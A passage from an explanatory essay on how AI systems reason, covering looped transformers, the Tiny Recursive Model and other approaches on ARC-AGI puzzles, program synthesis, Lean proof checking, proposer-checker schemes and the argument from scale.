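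They then trained language models of up to a billion parameters. Each score below is an average over several tests of the same kind. "Simple reasoning" includes following a chain of assignments (if a = 1 and c = a, what is c?).

| Layers | Recalling facts | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 different layers | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
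| 12 layers, run twice | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looping helped with reasoning much more than with memory. The four-layer network stored far fewer facts than the full one, but did better at simple reasoning when it ran its layers six times. This is direct evidence for the iteration thesis, because the comparison keeps the number of weights fixed and changes how often the network uses them. It also suggests that memorising facts depends on how many weights a network has, while reasoning through dependent steps depends on how many layers it runs in sequence, counting repeats.

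The result for maths is less certain. When Saunshi and colleagues looped only the middle layers, the maths score was 28.3, slightly below the full network's. In another experiment, they kept 24 separate layers but trained blocks of four to resemble each other. This raised the maths score from 29.3 to 36.4 without making the model worse at predicting text. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning similar operations at different depths, even if the layers don't repeat exactly.

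In theory, some problems need far fewer loops than written steps. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a one-layer looped transformer can combine a list of n rearrangements in a number of loops that grows like log n. In the cups problem, the model would combine the swaps in pairs, like the clerks, instead of writing a line for every swap. But each loop works on the whole list, so looping reduces waiting time more than it reduces the amount of arithmetic.

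Extra loops bring diminishing returns, as extra reasoning in text does. Each doubling of the number of layers run added about the same number of points to accuracy.

### A very small network

The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million parameters, but in October 2025 it beat many large language models on ARC puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built it from a single network with two layers. It keeps three things: the question x, its current answer y, and a set of working numbers z. Each cycle updates the working numbers six times and then the answer:

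z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z)

For a Sudoku, y is a filled-in grid that may contain mistakes, and z is roughly the working behind it. The network repeats this cycle three times per round and has up to 16 rounds to improve its answer. During training, the software compares the answer with the correct one after each round, and the next round starts from where the last one stopped.

The model solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower, at 37.0% and 4.9%, and Grok 4 scored much higher, at 66.7% and 16.0%. A version built for Sudoku solved 87.4% of very hard puzzles, while DeepSeek-R1 solved none. The Sudoku version had trained on 1,000 puzzles, each rearranged in 1,000 ways.

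On Sudoku, the model's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 87.4% as more looping increased the number of layers run in each round from 7 to 42, then fell slightly with further looping. Replacing the two layers with four, and looping less to keep the amount of computation similar, lowered accuracy to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network overfits, memorising the few training puzzles, but says no theory yet explains this.

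### Which part does the work?

The role of repetition is much less clear on ARC. The Tiny Recursive Model simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier design that also loops. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an ARC Prize Foundation analysis which found that letting the earlier model improve its answer over several rounds raised its score from 19% to 39%. Looping within each round added only about three points.

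The model also gets a lot of help from outside the loop. It makes 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids and swapping the colours, then uses the most common answer. Each version has its own embedding, a list of learned numbers that identifies the puzzle to the network. According to mvakde, these embeddings add more than 100 million weights that aren't counted in the figure of 7 million, which makes the system more like a lookup table. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) raises the same question of whether the score reflects general reasoning or a mix of puzzle-specific information and extra computation.

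The model also has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can solve the puzzle, and this can take a lot of compute even when the network is small and takes little to run. Training for ARC took about three days on four of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the ARC competition allows far less time, and an entry could process only about a hundredth as many training examples.

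The strongest evidence that looping isn't essential on ARC is mvakde's small transformer, which has eight ordinary layers and no loops. Training it from scratch and running it on all the test puzzles took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card and cost 67 cents. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, about the same as the Tiny Recursive Model, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

When mvakde removed the embedding for each puzzle, the score dropped to 24%. It dropped by the same amount when the network had no built-in information about the grid's layout and treated the squares as one long line. Training on each puzzle separately lowered it to 20%. So most of the score depends on how the network represents the puzzles and on learning from many of them together. The low price also depends on training on all the test puzzles' examples at once, whereas a person or a commercial model usually gets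 one puzzle at a time.

Another set of small networks, published on Hugging Face as *arc tiny transformer models*, shows how much training on the new puzzles matters. A transformer with 50 million parameters solved 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles before this training, and 47.75% with the training and 128 altered versions of each puzzle. Gradient descent also iterates, but each step changes the network's weights rather than its intermediate work, so it is closer to learning than to reasoning.

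Looping still produced large gains on Sudoku, which needs long chains of dependent steps. A large part of solving an ARC puzzle is seeing the right rule, and applying it often takes few such steps. We would expect this difference from the theorems about single passes.

BDH-CQ, a more recent model from the company Pathway, has 150 million parameters and writes no chain of thought. According to the newsletter article, which relied on material from Pathway, it solved 29.5% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at $0.0007 each, an eleventh of what GPT-5.6 Luna cost. But Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* says the model specialises in this kind of visual puzzle, whereas Luna can also write a letter or fix a program. A specialist would probably be cheaper even if both reasoned in the same way.

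### What hidden steps would save

Looping saves memory more reliably than computation. Twelve layers run twice need half as many weights as 24 different layers, but the same amount of arithmetic. Looping takes less computation than a chain of thought only if the loops replace enough words.

Suppose a model with 24 layers answers a 20-token question by writing 1,000 more tokens. Each new token goes through all 24 layers, so the model runs 24,000 layer-steps one after another. Now suppose a looped model could do the same job by running 12 layers over the question 100 times. It would also take 24,000 layer-steps, since each loop processes all 20 tokens. But the chip could process those tokens at the same time, so the user would wait for only 1,200 consecutive steps. For a longer question, the looped model would do more arithmetic in total but might still be faster.

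Hidden reasoning steps are harder to train than written ones. A model can learn written reasoning from textbooks, and because the text already exists, the training software can process all its tokens at once. Nobody has examples of correct hidden steps, and the software has to compute them one after another. The Tiny Recursive Model also ran out of memory when it was trained through longer loops. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) tries to guide looped language models better by rewarding the hidden steps as well as the answer. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) tries to bring hidden and written reasoning closer together. Published looped models are still much smaller than the leading commercial models, so their advantages may not carry over to that size.

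Hidden steps also prevent people from reading the reasoning. On a long task, a model reasoning in text usually has to write down its intermediate results, but with enough hidden steps it doesn't need to. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's method relies on a validator that can check each step, which is much easier if the steps are in words or symbols. Text is also easy to store, search and pass to another program, as the models playing ARC-AGI-3 did with their notes.

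A model can combine hidden steps with written ones. Saunshi and colleagues' looped language models write one token at a time but do more computation before each one. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) adapts the Tiny Recursive Model to work the same way, repeatedly refining the numbers that determine the next token before the model writes it. Such a model could do short calculations internally and write down only the results it needs later. A reader would then see fewer steps, with more hidden computation behind each one.

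## Would explicit programs and proof checkers be a better route?

A model that reasons in text or in hidden numbers has to carry out every step itself. It could instead write the steps as a program and let an ordinary computer run them. Chollet has long argued for systems that search for such programs. Mathematicians use a similar tool, the proof checker, which tests every step of a proof by exact rules.

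### Rules stored as curves

Chollet's argument starts from his view of a trained network as a smooth curve fitted to data. Such curves are poorly suited to rules that divide inputs into separate cases. One such rule gives 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even numbers. The simplest polynomial that gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 right is a cubic, and at 5 it gives −7 instead of 1. A one-line program that divides by 2 and returns the remainder is right for every whole number.

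Networks don't usually go wrong as wildly as cubics do, and they can learn exact pieces of a procedure, as Claude did with the last digits of sums. But learning those pieces can take a great many examples, and a good fit to the data doesn't guarantee the right answer far from that data.

In their 2024 talk, Knoop and Chollet compared a trained model to a road network, which connects only the places that somebody has already linked. Chollet thinks intelligence is more like a road-building company. One of his examples was the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said that language models could decode it for shifts that are common online but failed on unusual ones. He was describing the models of 2024, and his view that they could not adapt to even slight novelty has not held up well.

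Searching for programs is hard because there are so many of them. With 50 building blocks to choose from at each step, there are about 10¹⁷ programs of ten steps. If a network could narrow the choice to three plausible blocks at each step, only 59,049 would remain. Chollet therefore wants fuzzy matching to guide the search for exact programs, which then solve the problem. He compares this guidance to a glance at a map of the Paris metro, which rules out most of the bad routes but doesn't give the quickest one.

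### Searching for a rule

Here is a small puzzle in the style of ARC, again with digits for colours and 0 for an empty square:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 0 0 0 / 0 2 2 0 / 0 2 0 0 / 0 0 0 0 | 2 2 / 2 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 0 / 4 4 4 0 / 0 4 0 0 | 4 4 4 / 0 4 0 |
| Test | 0 0 0 0 / 7 0 7 0 / 7 0 7 0 / 0 0 0 0 | ? |

A system that uses program synthesis writes a candidate program, runs it on the examples and compares the results with the correct grids. Suppose it begins with "return the four middle squares". That works for Example 1, but for Example 2 it returns 0 0 / 4 4. The mismatch shows that the output has to follow the shape, so the system tries again:

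| Candidate program | Example 1 | Example 2 | Answer to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the four middle squares | right | wrong | rejected |
| Delete every empty row and column | right | right | 7 7 / 7 7 |
| Return the smallest rectangle that holds all the colour | right | right | 7 0 7 / 7 0 7 |

Two programs fit the examples but give different answers on the test. Most people would probably choose the rectangle, because the puzzle looks like cropping a picture, but the examples alone don't show which answer is right. A common remedy is to prefer the shortest program, but which one is shortest depends on the programming language. If the language has a "crop" command, the program that produces the rectangle is much shorter, so the designer's choice of commands is a kind of built-in intuition.

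*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a program fits the examples for the wrong reason. The researchers had a language model write many programs for each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. About 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples gave a wrong answer on the test grid. A majority vote among the fitting programs would have removed about half of these errors.

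### Programs or direct answers

Finding a program and then running it is called induction. Transduction instead predicts the finished grid directly from the examples, without stating a rule. Li and colleagues compared the two by training the same Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, on the same puzzles for each method. To make the training puzzles, they wrote 160 programs by hand and used OpenAI's models to recombine them into hundreds of thousands of puzzles. The table shows how many of the 400 public puzzles each method solved, with two tries per puzzle.

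| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Programs, up to 20,000 per puzzle | 38.0% |
| Direct answers | 29.1% |
| Direct answers, with extra training at test time | 39.3% |
| Programs first, then direct answers if no program fits | 54.4% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

The combination works because the system can test programs against the examples. If none fits, it falls back on a direct answer, which it cannot check.

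The two methods were good at different puzzles. In an earlier, smaller run, most of the solved puzzles were solved by only one method. The researchers retrained the networks from different random starting points and found much the same split, so it wasn't luck. Programs did better at counting and at combining several ideas. Direct answers did better on perceptual questions, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical, which are easy to judge by eye but fiddly to define in code.

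This is good evidence that a small network gains from having both methods. It doesn't compare programs with reasoning in text, because the network that answered directly had no chain of thought. A reasoning model can write out a rule in words, try it on the examples and then apply it, all within its chain of thought. This is close to Chollet's guess about o3, which ARC Prize quotes as "natural language program search". If he was right, the two routes are much harder to tell apart than they were in 2024.

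### Symbolic systems, networks and mixtures

AlexNot is a useful test of how far programs can go without a neural network. Case and Danger built it to solve ARC puzzles using only explicit code (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). It starts with hand-written pattern detectors for the kind of basic ideas ARC relies on, such as movement and counting. These guide an evolutionary search that repeatedly changes programs and favours those that explain the examples accurately and briefly. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle.

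The ARC-AGI-2 scores below are only roughly comparable because they come from several sets of puzzles. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize keeps a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models. The public leaderboard shows competition entries' scores on hidden puzzles, but a separate private set decides the winners, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

| System | Approach | Puzzles | Score |
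|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | program search, no network | public set | 13.3% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | program search plus a neural system | Kaggle leaderboard | 31.5% |
| A 76-million-parameter model | network trained from scratch | public leaderboard | 35.7% |
| Frieder's agents | language model that writes and tests programs | public leaderboard | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | commercial reasoning model | semi-private set | 90.4% |
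| Fields Model | not reported | private set | 91.3% |

The purely symbolic system, AlexNot, is far behind, but the test is somewhat unfair to it. As Case and Danger point out, the designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed every puzzle that brute-force program search could solve. The 2025 competition winner solved 24% of the puzzles, but it cost about 5,700 times as much per puzzle as AlexNot.

However, Case and Danger compare a score on public puzzles with other teams' scores on private ones. People who build a symbolic system can look at the public puzzles while deciding which ideas to include in it. For this reason, Li and colleagues don't count an older symbolic system's 39% on ARC-AGI-1 as a fair comparison.

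NVARC, the neural system in the second row, won the 2025 competition. Its 24% came from the private set, so the difference between 24% and 31.5% doesn't measure what AlexNot added. Case and Danger present AlexNot as proof that the symbolic half can do more than people expect, but they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

Frieder describes a mixture with a much larger neural part. Several copies of an open language model, shrunk to fit the competition's hardware, work on a puzzle separately. Each writes programs and runs them on the examples, then a "refiner" inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the score to a combination of many design and training choices, as the title *No Silver Bullets* suggests.

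Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the private ranking. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" but doesn't explain how Chen's system works, so its score isn't evidence for either route. A commercial reasoning model can do about as well, since ARC Prize reports a score of 90.4% for Claude Opus 5, though Claude's developers didn't have to keep within the competition's hardware limits.

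### Writing a game as a program

In the games of ARC-AGI-3, a model can make some moves, then write a program that simulates the game by predicting the next screen from the current screen and the player's action. It can replay its recorded moves in the program and look for mismatches. Once the program reproduces every screen so far, the model can test long plans in it without using real moves.

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues introduced in July 2026, works this way. Claude models reached 99% on the public games, and the announcement, as quoted by the Hacker News user westurner, reports a score of 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement also compares two ways of fixing a failed theory. When experiments couldn't detect the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, the physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept it and added rules to explain why, while Einstein dropped it. Similarly,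 when a model's program predicts the wrong screen, the model can add an exception or revise its account of which objects the game contains.

These scores don't show that the program made the difference, since harnesses vary in many other ways. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where teams submit their own results, one system that keeps its model of the game in Python files scored 19.8% on the public games. OPINE-World, in which one agent plays while another rewrites the program and tries to find faults in it, scored 78.4%.

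Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran a more careful comparison. Four versions of the same agent played the 25 public games. One only had to keep a written description of the game. Another also had to maintain a working program. A third had to simplify that program regularly as well. The last had to do all of this and was also told to replay every recorded move, checking that the program reproduced each screen exactly. The table shows their scores:

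| Model and effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

The version with checks came first every time, but sometimes only just, and it used roughly two to three and a half times as many tokens (weighted by price) as the text version. A program without checks was no help to GPT-5.5, which did better with plain text. Moving to a stronger model usually mattered more than any of these choices. (The Sol runs used an updated harness, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.)

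The text version could still write and run short scripts, so Rodionov's experiment measures the value of maintaining a complete program of the game rather than the value of code in general. It also has only one attempt per game in each condition, and scores vary a lot between attempts. On one game, the version with checks scored under 5 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, but 100 with the weaker GPT-5.4 at the same effort. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games did, so its training data may have included them.

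Models often write code without being required to. The company behind Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, reports that its agent wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote separate solvers for a maze, for combat and for moving patrols, and another script that compared its predictions with its observations. But Astra also scored 99.9% on unpublished games with the provider adapter, which gave it nowhere to run code. Explicit programs therefore seem to be convenient but not necessary for a strong enough model in games of this size.

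### What a proof checker adds

A program that passes three examples may fail on the fourth, and one that reproduces every recorded move may be wrong about the next. Mathematics allows a complete check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. To prove that the order doesn't matter when adding two natural numbers, a user can write:

example (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b

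The claim comes before ":=", and the proof comes after it. Here the proof cites a theorem from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes exactly this claim. If a language model had written Nat.add_assoc, a theorem about regrouping sums instead of reordering them, Lean would have rejected it. Fuzzy matching tends to make plausible mistakes like this one, but Lean checks proofs by exact rules that don't take plausibility into account.

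Google DeepMind built AlphaProof around this check. A network proposes steps in a Lean proof, a search explores the promising ones, and Lean rejects any that are invalid. The proofs that pass become training data, so the network learns only from correct reasoning. In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Their combined score reached the silver-medal standard. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

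Lean also checks each step as it is added, so a search can discard an invalid step without finishing the proof. But Lean doesn't check whether a valid step helps complete the proof, and AlphaProof relies on its network for that.

The kernel checks a proof only against the statement that somebody typed in. For example, (a − b) + b = a is true in ordinary arithmetic but not for Lean's natural numbers. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, and with a = 3 and b = 5 the left side equals 5. A statement in Lean can therefore mean something other than what its author intended, and then even a correct proof doesn't establish what the author wanted to prove. Outside mathematics and software, most questions, such as whether a company should open an office in Lagos, have no exact statement for a kernel to check.

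Models can also find proofs without a proof checker. In 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary English. The unit distance proof of 2026 also came from a general model, and human mathematicians checked it. Lean's advantage is that checking takes very little compute and no expert attention, which matters more as models produce more and longer proofs.

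### A proposer and a checker

Kambhampati has proposed a general version of this arrangement, called LLM-Modulo. A language model generates a plan, and a set of critics checks it. Some critics are exact programs that test, for example, whether each action in the plan is possible at the point where it occurs. Software collects the critics' feedback and sends it to the model, which tries again. The system returns a plan only after the critics accept it.

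A reasoning model working alone also proposes, criticizes and revises, but it checks its own work. In Kambhampati's scheme, the guarantee that accepted plans are sound comes entirely from the outside check, so it holds whether the model found them by retrieval, luck or real insight.

A little arithmetic shows why the quality of the check matters so much. Suppose the model's attempts are right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right attempt but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

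p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

On a hard problem where only 1% of attempts are right, the results are:

| Wrong attempts that the checker accepts | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |

So a checker that catches nine mistakes out of ten is nearly useless here. A model that checks itself may also miss a mistake because the misunderstanding that caused it makes the wrong answer look right. In 2024 Kambhampati's group reported that GPT-4 tended to do worse on puzzles and planning problems when it criticised its own answers, and better when an exact program criticised them.

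That finding is about a model with little training in checking its work. Reinforcement learning has since taught models to recheck their steps, and they could hardly have produced the long proofs of 2026 without finding their own mistakes. Kambhampati's scheme is still the safer choice where an exact checker exists. Without one, it is less clear what to do, because critics that only estimate quality bring back the problem in the table.

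Many successful systems use a language model to propose solutions and something else to check them. Rodionov lists AlphaGeometry, AlphaCode, which writes competition programs, and FunSearch, which looks for new mathematical constructions. These systems are evidence against relying on fuzzy steps alone, but they also show how much the fuzzy part contributes, since a checker can reject bad proofs without suggesting good ones.

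### The argument from scale

Some researchers distrust all such designs. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems helps for a while, but that general methods using more computation eventually do better. This happened in both chess and Go. Knoop gives a similar account, though he disagrees with its conclusion. The price of computation has fallen about a hundredfold every decade, so by his estimate a training run that would have cost $40 billion in 2013 cost $400 million in 2023 and will cost $4 million in 2033. As computation gets cheaper, methods that improve with it gain a growing advantage over clever designs that don't.

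The history of ARC fits this fairly well. Hand-built program search led the field in 2020, when GPT-3 scored zero, but language models now score far higher than that search did. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern on a smaller scale. Writing more programs by hand soon stopped helping their networks, but generating more puzzles from the same programs kept helping. In Rodionov's comparison, using a better model usually helped more than using a better harness.

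Knoop objects that brute-force search becomes impractical. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples, scoring 43%. Each further gain required multiplying the number of programs, and Knoop estimated that beating the test would take more than 100 million per puzzle, about 50,000 times as many as Greenblatt used. With prices falling a hundredfold per decade, a search that large would take some 23 years to become as cheap as Greenblatt's run.

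In fact, o3 reached 76% two months later. OpenAI used a lot of computation to get that score, but o3 was also much better trained, so its attempts were far more likely to be right. More computation helped most when it was used to improve the guesses. Knoop was right that blind repetition wouldn't be enough, but he was wrong to think the existing approach was stuck.

Sutton's essay also names learning and search as the two general methods that keep improving with computation. Searching for programs is a form of search, and a proof checker contains no human opinions about which proofs are promising. The argument from scale therefore counts against AlexNot's hand-written pattern detectors, and perhaps against elaborate harnesses, but not against programs or checkers in general. Using a large model that writes programs without being told to is consistent with both Sutton's advice and Chollet's.

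ARC may also understate the value of programs, because each puzzle has its own rule, which a solver applies to only one or two test grids. A payroll system applies the same rules millions of times. A program takes effort to write but very little computation to run again, while a model that reasons through each payslip has to repeat all its work and could make a mistake each time. For work like that, the best use of a language model is to write the program once and have a person check it.

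In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet goes further and describes a system that stores useful pieces of code in a growing library, as a software engineer does, and draws on them for each new problem. His research company, Ndea, is trying to build it. The systems above mostly don't test this idea. Rodionov's agents began every game with an empty folder, and Li and colleagues say their system gets no better at learning by solving new puzzles. We don't yet know whether such a library would let a machine learn from as few examples as people need.
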